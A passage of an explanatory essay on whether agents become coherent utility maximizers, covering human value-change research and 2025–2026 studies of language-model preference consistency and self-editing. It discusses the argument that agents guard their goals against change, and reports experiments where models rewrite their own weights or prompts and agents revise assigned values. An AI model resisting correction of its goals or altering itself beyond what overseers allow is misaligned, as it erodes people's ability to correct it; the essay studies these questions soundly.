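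Both writers allow exceptions. An agent may delete a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. It may also adopt a desire for revenge to deter others from harming it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products. In each case the agent drops or adds a goal because doing so serves the goals it already has.

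Bostrom's other exception is an agent that has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming motivated by compassion. He also observes that people often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are.

### Pills, promises and pledges

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate.

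A general dislike of pills can't explain that difference, since all the improvements came from drugs. That dislike may matter more when the aim is to make people morally better. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* describes an American study in which 293 people read about a 13-year-old bully whose school offered a programme to increase empathy, using either a pill or a video game. It concludes that the public disapproves of biomedical means of moral improvement but is open to other means.

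In Riis and colleagues' studies, people's moral objections to a drug predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. When advertisements presented a drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. They may have been protecting an idea of who they were more than any particular goal. A shy person, for example, could become socially comfortable without changing their goals.

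The philosopher Derek Parfit gives a clearer example of guarding a goal in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years and, as a socialist, means to give the land to the peasants. Because the nobleman knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

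The Russian's promise puts the goal-preservation argument into practice. Bostrom similarly suggests that for software agents that can copy themselves and swap memories, keeping the same goals might be a large part of survival. But the promise is troubling because the Russian's older self will also be a person and may have good reasons for changing his mind. If he has learned by then that the peasants would be better off with a school than with the land, his wife must either break her promise or go along with a plan that neither of them thinks best.

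Some members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, take similar precautions. Thousands of people have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income, and some say they signed partly because they feared becoming less generous. That fear is reasonable, since informal counts that members of the movement published in 2018 suggested that roughly two in five committed people leave within about five years. However, the counts were small or missed people who had stopped answering surveys, and someone who leaves a movement may still hold its values. The pledge is much weaker than the Russian's document because no one can enforce it.

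People who expect their values to change can instead keep their options open. In *We change more than we expect*, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the same movement, draws this lesson from the research.

### Expecting to stay the same

That research is *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), whose subjects were mostly visitors to the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the study of values, 2,717 people aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten values, such as security, success and pleasure. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. Quoidbach and colleagues compared people's predictions with the memories of people ten years older, so 30-year-olds looking forward and 40-year-olds looking back were describing the same decade of life.

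At every age, people predicted less change than the older group reported. The gap was smaller among older people but did not disappear. Studies of personality and of favourite music, food and holidays gave similar results. In another experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, while others said they would pay only $80 for a concert in the coming week by their favourite band of ten years ago.

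Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues relied on people's memories of how much they had changed instead of measuring the change. The researchers had a partial answer for personality. Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about nine years apart, had changed by about as much as the French subjects remembered changing, but there was no such check for values.

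The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a more serious, statistical objection. Suppose a man's attachment to tradition is equally likely to rise or fall by two points over ten years. His best prediction is no change, even though he is certain to change by two points. The same problem affects the questions about favourites. If each of five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, the best guess for each is that it will stay the same, even though two will change on average. But the objection doesn't explain the result of a further study, which asked 1,163 people only how much they had changed or would change "as a person", a question that doesn't require guessing a direction. People again expected less change than older people remembered.

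*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tested 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On average, the students' values and personalities changed more than the students had predicted or later remembered. They mainly failed to foresee decline. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell had predicted an average rise of about 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores fell by 12. Some of this change must be noise, because people's answers to such short questionnaires vary even over two weeks. Ellenberg's objection also applies to the comparison of total change. Still, noise alone would not make people expect to improve.

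Whether researchers look at averages or individuals can even reverse the conclusion. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) examined how 2,390 Americans expected their life satisfaction to change. On average, they predicted slightly too little change, but only 36% of individuals did so, while 38% were accurate and 26% predicted too much. Life satisfaction is not a value, but studies of values face the same choice between averages and individuals.

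People expect some change in their values. In the first of four studies in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020), British students said that helpfulness, honesty and equality had become more important to them and would keep becoming more important, and they said the same about power, wealth and success. When values change, these two groups of values usually move in opposite directions, so the students were probably expecting to combine aims that tend to compete.

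People can underestimate how much they will change without resisting change. Someone who would pay $129 for a concert in ten years' time assumes her taste in music will last, so she isn't trying to protect it. This may be why so few people take precautions like the Russian's, and it makes the lack of precautions poor evidence that people don't mind their values changing. Pride in one's present self isn't the only cause of the mistake, because people also make it about other people. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change in the population over a lifetime. The participants rated personality as changing less than nearly everything else, although data on about 167,000 people showed that it changes at least as much as characteristics such as income and life satisfaction.

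### Calmer, but not kinder

If people protect their goals and change whatever helps achieve them, they should want to be more productive before they want to be more compassionate. Sun and Goodwin (2019), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, found roughly this. They asked 800 people how much they should change, and asked 958 others who knew them well the same question about them. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits such as honesty and compassion than in traits such as anxiety and sociability. People generally wanted to improve most where they were weakest, but this was less true of moral traits.

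That fits the goal-preservation argument, but there are simpler explanations. Sun and Berman examined several in *What's In It for Me?*, a set of four studies. According to London Business School, they concluded that people already consider themselves highly moral and mainly want traits that will help them achieve their goals or, to a lesser extent, make them happier. A man who thinks he is honest enough has no reason to work on his honesty, but he might not object to becoming more honest. Testing whether he would resist that change would require offering him an easy way to make it.

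The finding about usefulness is better evidence for the argument. It suggests that people choose which traits to change based on what they already want, as an agent with settled goals would. The ethicists who condemned meat and still ate it may have had the same priorities.

### Parents, students and converts

Some people choose to change what they care about. Bostrom gives the example of a person who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to attend mass and take holy water until belief came. Students go to university knowing that it may change them. Foad and colleagues cite a study that followed students through college and found that they came to care less about extrinsic goals such as money and status.

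People who make such choices may not welcome the change itself. A student may want a degree and accept new values as a side effect, much as the poor system accepts new goals for money. Bostrom suggests that a prospective parent may have a fixed goal that only a change of values can achieve, such as having the experiences of a parent or becoming someone who cares about a child. If every welcome change works like this, people protect their deepest goals and change only the shallower ones.

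The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work makes it plausible that people can change their desires without abandoning their higher-order goals. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt argues that people are distinctive in having wants about their wants. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving, to understand his patients better, but does not want it to make him take the drug.

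But Frankfurt's account gives no reason to think higher-order goals stay fixed. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a want about wants is still only a want, and it is not obvious why it should have more authority than the others. The addict may stop wanting to be free of his craving, or be torn about that too. And if only his highest goal is fixed, we can no longer use the goal-preservation argument to predict which everyday goals he will defend.

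In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some choices cannot begin from a fixed goal. A woman who has never had a child cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, and having one may also change her preferences. She therefore cannot assign parenthood a utility based on what it would be like, so she cannot calculate its expected utility on that basis. Critics reply that she can ask parents or consult surveys. These may tell her how satisfied parents are on average, but she still has to decide whether the satisfaction of a person with different values should count in favour of becoming that person.

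Paul suggests that the woman can instead decide whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be like. We could call that discovery a fixed goal. But she could make equally surprising discoveries about herself by joining a cult, so curiosity alone cannot explain why she would choose parenthood and avoid the cult. She also needs a standard for which discoveries are worth making, and parenthood might change that standard.

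Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people trying to acquire a value they can only partly appreciate. A student takes a class in classical music because she suspects the music is worth loving. At first she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. If she only wanted to impress a friend, she could stop once the friend was impressed. But she thinks her present reasons are inadequate and hopes to replace them with those of someone who loves the music.

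We can say that the music student's fixed goal is to love what is worth loving in music. The wording of this goal stays the same throughout the class, but what it means to her depends on what she learns. On Callard's view, she measures her present tastes against the ones she is trying to acquire, whereas in the goal-preservation argument an agent judges its future goals by its present ones. Describing her as protecting a fixed goal hides this difference and does little to help us predict which music she will end up defending.

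Richard Pettigrew's proposal in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) is the easiest to write as a utility function. Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and scores each possible life by a weighted average of how good each self in that life considers it. Here is an invented example for a woman deciding whether to have a child:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
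|---|---|---|---|
| Value of life without a child | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Value of life with a child | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The future self in each row is the one who would live that life. If the weights are 0.1 for the past, 0.5 for the present and 0.4 for the future, life without a child scores 7.0 and life with one scores 6.6. If she moves 0.2 of the weight from the present to the future, the scores become 7.2 and 7.8, so she should have the child. The kind of agent Omohundro describes gives all the weight to its present goals, so it would choose life without a child.

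At any one moment, the woman can be coherent while allowing for changes in her values. But her weighted average is a fixed goal only if the weights and each self's values stay the same. In five years, a different self will be the present one, and if it gets the largest weight, she may rank the two lives differently. She could avoid this by giving each year of her life a permanent weight, but then she would have to give this year's values no more weight now than she will when she looks back on them at eighty. Averaging also requires her to compare the strength of different selves' preferences on a common scale, which is as difficult as comparing the preferences of different people.

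### A goal has to be settled before anyone can guard it

People seem most protective of values they regard as part of who they are, such as the Russian's socialism. They are more willing to change traits that help them get what they already want. They are also open to changing a value when they think they have more to learn about it, as the music student does, or when they expect to be glad of the change, as many parents do. The evidence for this pattern is thin. Most of it is what people say they want or expect, and researchers have hardly tested whether people would refuse a real offer to change a central value.

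We can always describe people who welcome changes in their values as pursuing a higher goal that never changes, but if we invent that goal after seeing what they did, it explains no more than Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.

The goal-preservation argument also fits awkwardly with the claim that agents become coherent. It assumes an agent with a single utility function to protect, whereas someone with conflicting values has to change at least one of them to become coherent. Bostrom accepts that people might change some of their final goals to make them more consistent, and Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals before protecting them. "Clarify" is accurate if the candidate in the dean's office already cares most about money and only has to notice it. But if the candidate's three circular preferences are equally sincere, there is no underlying ranking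 to discover. The goal-preservation argument will then give the candidate a reason to keep whichever ranking they adopt.

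## Do AI models become more coherent as they become more capable?

Omohundro made the convergence claim about machines, not people, and researchers have begun to test it on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times and compare small models with large ones. But they use "coherent" to mean several different things, some of which have little to do with the axioms.

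### Ranking sixty animals, people and machines

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked people he knew to rank a list of 60 animals, famous people, organizations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which the question described partly as how well a single fixed utility function could explain a thing's behaviour. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in every category, the second group tended to rank things as less coherent when the first group had ranked them as more intelligent.

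There were only eleven raters, all with similar scientific backgrounds, and those who ranked coherence often disagreed widely. They may have understood the question differently. They may also have had more trouble identifying the aims of intelligent creatures and mistaken that for a lack of consistent aims. A sea anemone does a few things repeatedly, so a simple goal seems to explain its behavior. A large company has hundreds of aims and will look less coherent even if it trades them off consistently.

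### How much of a model's error is random?

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these impressions with a measurement. They split a model's error into a systematic part, which is the square of the distance between its average answer and the right one, and a random part, which is the variance of its answers. Their measure, error incoherence, is the random part's share of the total. In this invented example, the right answer is 10 and each model answers many times:

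| Model | Answers | Systematic part | Random part | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 11 or 13, equally often | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| C | 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| D | 9.9 or 10.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their error became. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, its errors were more random, though it was about as accurate as when it reasoned briefly. The pattern therefore isn't fully explained by harder questions leading to longer reasoning.

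The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but the systematic part shrank faster than the random part. In a later summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

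Error incoherence is useful for predicting whether an AI's failures will resemble accidents or the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, but it doesn't test the convergence claim, because it doesn't measure whether an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. Model D is by far the most accurate of the four models, yet it gets the worst possible score, while a broken program that answers 50 to every question would get the best. The candidate in the dean's office would also score well, because someone who makes the same three swaps every time shows no random variation.

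### Fitting a utility function to a chatbot

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering*. A preference here is just a tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

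They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the choices, assuming that the utility a model assigns to an outcome varies around an average from one question to the next. If two outcomes have averages that differ by 1, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher average 84% of the time.

Larger models were more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The chance that a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. It would be 25% for a model that chose at random, since two of the eight ways to answer the three pairwise comparisons form a cycle. This is the best evidence that more capable models are more coherent.

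The results of Mazeika and colleagues are weaker evidence for completeness than for transitivity. They treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but the models had to answer "A" or "B". The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that is exactly indifferent from one that, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, has no ranking. A model that always picks the first option will also look indifferent, because its answers split evenly when the two orders are pooled. Neither decisiveness nor a lack of cycles is evidence about independence, the axiom that Savage and Allais disagreed about.

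### Choosing a task and then doing it

The choices that Mazeika and colleagues' models made had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they picked. Some tasks were questions, mostly from Quora, and others were professional work. In a separate test, models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This difference was larger in more capable models, which one would not expect if developers had simply trained them to be useful.

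On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). But some models strongly tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. When Wang and colleagues left these models out, the correlation among the remaining 14 was −0.60. The correlation based only on the models' rank order weakened from −0.65 to −0.43, which is weak enough that it could be chance. On the professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be chance.

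Cycles are incoherent whether they come from position or something else, so Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results. But the cause matters for the convergence claim, because some of the improvement may come from capable models losing a crude habit rather than resolving conflicts between things they value. Similarly, much of the advantage of more able people seemed to come from making fewer slips.

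### Making one option better

Utilities that fit a fixed list of outcomes may not fit slightly different ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes into seven-rung ladders by adding three weaker and three stronger versions of each. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a species losing most of its habitat to the same species recovering completely. Models compared every rung with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

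Moving up a ladder should never make a model less likely to choose the rung. If it chooses the fourth rung over some other outcome 10 times out of 20, but the fifth only 9 times, it fails. On average, the models passed about 60% of these tests. These are the pass rates for the six models tested both with and without reasoning before they answered:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
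| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |

Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model a lot, but size did not help consistently, since Mini did better than the larger standard version. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, passed 60% of its tests without reasoning. When models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the higher one 97% of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which rungs were better.

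But a high score is not always a good sign. A model that rejected every rung in favour of the other outcome would pass, because its choices would never move in the wrong direction. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from rung to rung. The test is also very strict, since one choice in 20 can decide the result. Most models' choices roughly followed the ladders, with small dips.

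Models failed most often on ladders about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreement about these subjects in the text they learned from.

### One ordering or several?

If a model has learned from people with different values, it may have several sets of preferences instead of one. Suppose it ranks three options A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A another third, and C > A > B the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but overall the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

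*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) looked for such mixtures in seven models. The models compared jokes, people whom a runaway car might kill, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of atoms. If a model with a single ordering and evenly spread noise chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same.

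But the noise may be greater for some options than for others. Suppose B always has a utility of 1 and C always has 0, while A's utility has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. The model will choose B over C every time, but A over B only 60% of the time and A over C only 69%. It breaks the rule even though it has a single underlying order. Mazeika and colleagues' method allows for uneven noise, so many of the violations may be compatible with their utilities, but outright cycles are not. In one such cycle, a model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

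In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted choices not used to fit it at least as well as a single ordering did, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and half-lives. A newer, larger model did not always have fewer orderings. Gemma 4 31B had fewer than the older, smaller Gemma 3 12B for the car dilemmas (one versus about two) but more for jokes (about three versus one).

A model may produce several orderings because it is confused, rather than because it has several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. This is confusion about a fact, and some of the moral orderings may have the same cause.

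Pooling a model's answers can also make them look more orderly than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models to judge, without reasoning first, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, which differed in the severity of the violations or the order of the options. Each set compared seven kinds of violation, such as disloyalty and physical harm. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more frequent choices fitted a single ranking, but only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

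When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, the answers of four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. But for three of these four, the ranking from the averaged answers matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the results in 26 of 30 comparisons. This is a reason for caution about Chawla and colleagues' mixtures, which don't account for wording or order.

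Still, 36 consistent sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven violations form 21 pairs, and choosing at random in each pair would give a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

### An option nobody should choose

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on imaginary investments with different expected returns and risks. No model favoured an investment with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. After Buchanan and Foster corrected for position, the models' choices were transitive in 86% to 100% of the cases that tested transitivity.

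The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was inferior to the first two. Adding it should not change the odds of choosing the first over the second. If the odds change by a factor of r in either direction, the model scores 2/(1 + r), so it scores 1 if they stay the same and 0.67 if they double or halve. The models' average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Again, larger models did not always score higher. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.76.

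The lowest score, 0.12, corresponds to odds that change about fifteenfold, but even this may alter few choices. If a model chooses the first investment over the second 99.9% of the time and the odds fall fifteenfold, it will still choose the first about 98.5% of the time. The extra option is most likely to change the model's choice when it is almost indifferent between the other two. The Ohio experiment tested independence of irrelevant alternatives by looking at which option people picked, not how strongly they favoured it. A model could usually satisfy that version of the axiom and still score badly here.

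### Will a model work for what it prefers?

A utility maximizer uses the same utilities to decide what to choose and how hard to try. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted further choices correctly 94% of the time. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

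Other AI models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which could be chance. The models doing the work were capable of better, because when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The outcome at stake did have some effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

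The experiment shows that a utility function can predict a model's choices between descriptions but fail to predict what the model does elsewhere. It does not prove that the preferences are meaningless, because a model may prefer an outcome without believing that its essay will bring it about. The task choices that Wang and colleagues studied are closer to ordinary behaviour, though they don't show whether a model works harder on a task it likes.

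### Why the results need not conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers count failures. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among three outcomes at a time, while Wasson and colleagues counted failures to rank a whole set of seven violations. Each set contains 35 groups of three, and a cycle in any one of them rules out a consistent ranking. If each of the 24 sets that failed had only one cycle, cycles would make up 1.1% of the groups across all the sets, close to the rate in Mazeika and colleagues' largest models. The true figure is probably higher, but a 40% failure rate for whole rankings is compatible with a low rate of cycles.

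The ladders have the same property. If the dips were independent, a model that avoided a dip at each of the six steps 92% of the time would pass only about 61% of the tests. A utility function can therefore predict most of a model's choices even when the model's preferences are out of order somewhere in a long series.

Whether more capable models are more coherent also depends on the test. Larger models have fewer cycles in their preferences, especially when researchers compare very weak models with very strong ones. But they are not reliably better at keeping their preferences in order when an outcome improves slightly, or at ignoring an inferior option.

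Even the favourable trend is not evidence that models reform themselves, because Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared separate models, which developers had trained in different ways. Training can clearly shape preferences. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of two attitudes to risk, its choices closely matched the attitude they had picked. Such training is the second of Grace's three routes to coherence, in which an agent's creators make it coherent.

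Reasoning before answering is closer to reflection, and it helped the GPT-5.4 models on the ladders. But those models answered each comparison separately, so they couldn't detect conflicts among their choices. None of these experiments gave a language model a chance to review its inconsistent answers and decide whether to change them, as Allais did for Savage.

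## Which differences between people and AI systems affect the inference?

Savage could overrule his attraction to Gamble 4, but he could not get rid of it. Developers can change a language model's inclinations themselves, because these depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If people stay incoherent mainly because they cannot edit themselves, their incoherence is weak evidence about AI. It is stronger evidence if they stay incoherent because becoming coherent isn't worth the effort, or because they don't want to.

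### Editing a model

Developers can test a change to a model on a copy, which a person can't do with a change to their personality. Developers can give the original and the changed copy the same questions, and delete the copy if the change does harm.

Models have begun to edit themselves too. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice maths problems, and a way to compare its edited and unedited versions. They blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out each change by reasoning. Its main fault was often failing to finish an answer, sometimes repeating one sentence until it ran out of space. In the best session, it raised one setting by the same amount in many of its layers, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

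The model withdrew its edits in five of the eight sessions of this kind, and smaller models from the same family did much worse. One model with 9 billion weights tried adding random noise to its weights, then submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Still, self-editing takes a few hours, far less than the semester students needed to improve on four rules of reasoning.

The model had marked answers showing what counted as better. Preferences have no such answers, but coherence can be checked without them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about share prices, then calculated how much a bettor could be certain of winning if those probabilities set the prices of bets. One model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The first two numbers should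 add up to the third. Because they don't, a bettor who buys a $1 bet on each of the first two and sells a $1 bet on the third makes 3.34 cents whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to reduce these guaranteed winnings, which developers could do without knowing how the share prices moved.

Finding a conflict doesn't settle how to resolve it, though. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) describes what happened when researchers adjusted a model's probabilities to make them coherent. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. To see how accuracy can fall, suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 70% and a paraphrase of it 20%. Moving both to 45% makes them agree, but now the model leans the wrong way on both. (By the squared-error score used earlier, it has improved,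 from 0.73 to 0.605.)

### Who would do the editing, and toward what?

Developers have a reason to remove incoherence that costs their customers money. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it for $2 more to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for what used to cost $5. Buchanan and Foster also warn that someone could exploit a model's circular choices to take money from the person it acts for. People who lose their own money this way have a reason to change, but an assistant spending someone else's may not, so the user has to notice the loss and the developer has to fix the assistant.

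Developers don't need to build an expected utility maximizer to fix such faults. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers should aim for systems that follow instructions safely, and needn't give them long-term goals that we would be happy to see pursued as hard as possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that imposing a strict utility function would backfire, because the system would exploit loopholes to raise its score at its users' expense and would have to evaluate a vast number of possible plans. The first objection applies to a badly chosen utility function, and a coherent agent could have a better one. The second applies only to an agent that explicitly calculates the utility of its plans, which coherence doesn't require.

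Systems that edit themselves may not aim for coherence either. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. Some runs had no assigned goal, while in others the model had to make itself happier or better. Two Claude models decided in all 18 of their runs that no more changes were needed, but GPT-4o did so in only one of nine. The model generally mattered more than the goal. All six models kept endorsing honesty, clarity and curiosity, even in a run of 101 versions, though Stroganov measured the content of the prompts and not the models' subsequent behavior.

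In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), some agents could revise their assigned values after every round of a programming test. Performance differences between agents with different values shrank to about a third. Agents that started with the worst-performing value improved, but those that started with the best one got worse, although they could have kept it. Neither experiment tested whether preferences satisfied the axioms, but both suggest that the outcome of self-editing depends heavily on how a system starts out and what it treats as an improvement.

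### Small losses, many copies

AI systems should drop some inconsistencies that people sensibly ignore, because computation is cheap and one correction can apply to every copy of a system. A person who loses $2 every five years to a preference reversal should leave it alone. But if bettors could win 3.34 cents from a model's forecasts a million times a day, they would take $33,400 a day, and almost any correction would be worth making.

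But nobody was betting against Andrews and Sarkar's models. Adam Bales, whose argument Harris summarizes, points out that an agent gains nothing by protecting itself from exploitation that never happens. An agent that is immune to money pumps can still lose its savings to someone who knows more about the stock market. Full immunity would take an impractical amount of computation, so the agent might do better to learn about stocks instead.

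Bales also observes that company boards often decide by majority vote. Majority votes can produce circular preferences even when each director's own ranking is transitive, yet competition has not forced companies to give up majority voting. Bales thinks AI systems may come close to avoiding exploitation in situations where someone is likely to attempt it. Even then, they need not maximize expected utility, because an agent can violate continuity without exposing itself to a certain loss.

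The pressure to become coherent could grow if AI systems increasingly deal with one another. *Agency and Coherence* argues that coherent agents will seek out incoherent ones to exploit, whereas a model trained on its own falls only into the traps it happens to encounter.

Training can also miss incoherence because it rewards success on tasks. If a model answers two related questions in separate conversations, both answers may score well even if they conflict. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model's incoherence nearly disappeared when they asked for all 14 related probabilities together. When they asked for each one separately, an irrelevant remark could make the incoherence about ten times worse. The model could answer coherently but usually had no occasion to, much like a person who sees only one description of a choice.

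Training for accuracy may still make models somewhat more coherent. Across the 15 models, those with more coherent forecasts tended to have more accurate ones (a rank correlation of 0.91).

### Coherent as far as we can tell

Arbital defends a version of the convergence claim that takes this into account. It argues that harmful incoherence wastes resources, as in the circular taxi rides, and that any strong, general process of improvement will tend to remove the waste, whether the agent or its programmers make the changes. If a human can predict a violation of coherence, finding it must take little computation, so a more capable agent can find it too. We therefore shouldn't be able to predict any large violation by a sufficiently optimized agent.

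This claim is about how the agent looks to a weaker observer. For example, a club player cannot predict where a grandmaster will go wrong, but a strong chess program may find many mistakes in the grandmaster's play.

Arbital gives an example of incoherence that could remain even in advanced agents. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that theorem A is true. It is then asked how likely it is that A and another statement, B, are both true. B is very useful for proving A, so the agent, now thinking of the proof, answers 40%. The chance that both are true can't be higher than the chance that A is true, but the agent never compared the two estimates. Arbital's expectation is only that we won't be able to predict large cases of such incoherence.

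There are exceptions. Developers might get a powerful system by using enormous computing power on a fixed method and preventing the system from changing itself. A training process might also reliably overlook one kind of incoherence. Current training seems to do so, since a user's stray remark predictably makes some models' forecasts less coherent. A defender of Arbital's claim could reply that these models are not yet optimized enough, or that the incoherence does too little damage to matter. Both replies are reasonable, but together they make the claim hard to test, because whenever a violation persists, a defender can say that it was harmless or that the agent was too weak.

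### Would a more intelligent agent want to be coherent?

Some people still made the Allais choices after reading Savage's argument against them. If they had noticed something true about risk, a more intelligent agent could notice it too. But if they were only acting on a human feeling, such as dread of regret, a machine without that feeling would have no reason to make the same choices.

Some arguments for these departures would transfer to AI systems better than others. Buchak's defence of caution is weak for an agent that considers many independent gambles together, as a system with thousands of copies could, though it is stronger if every copy bets on the same event. The mother in Machina's example has a reason to toss a coin, and that reason doesn't depend on her psychology. If fairness matters, an AI system allocating a scarce medicine could also have a reason to toss a coin between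 two patients. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid losses by keeping track of what it has turned down.

Today's models learned from human writing, so their answers about the axioms won't settle whether people's reasons are good. A model's defense of the Allais pattern may only repeat our intuitions, and its rejection of the pattern may repeat a textbook. Arbital itself allows that something undiscovered may be better than expected utility theory.

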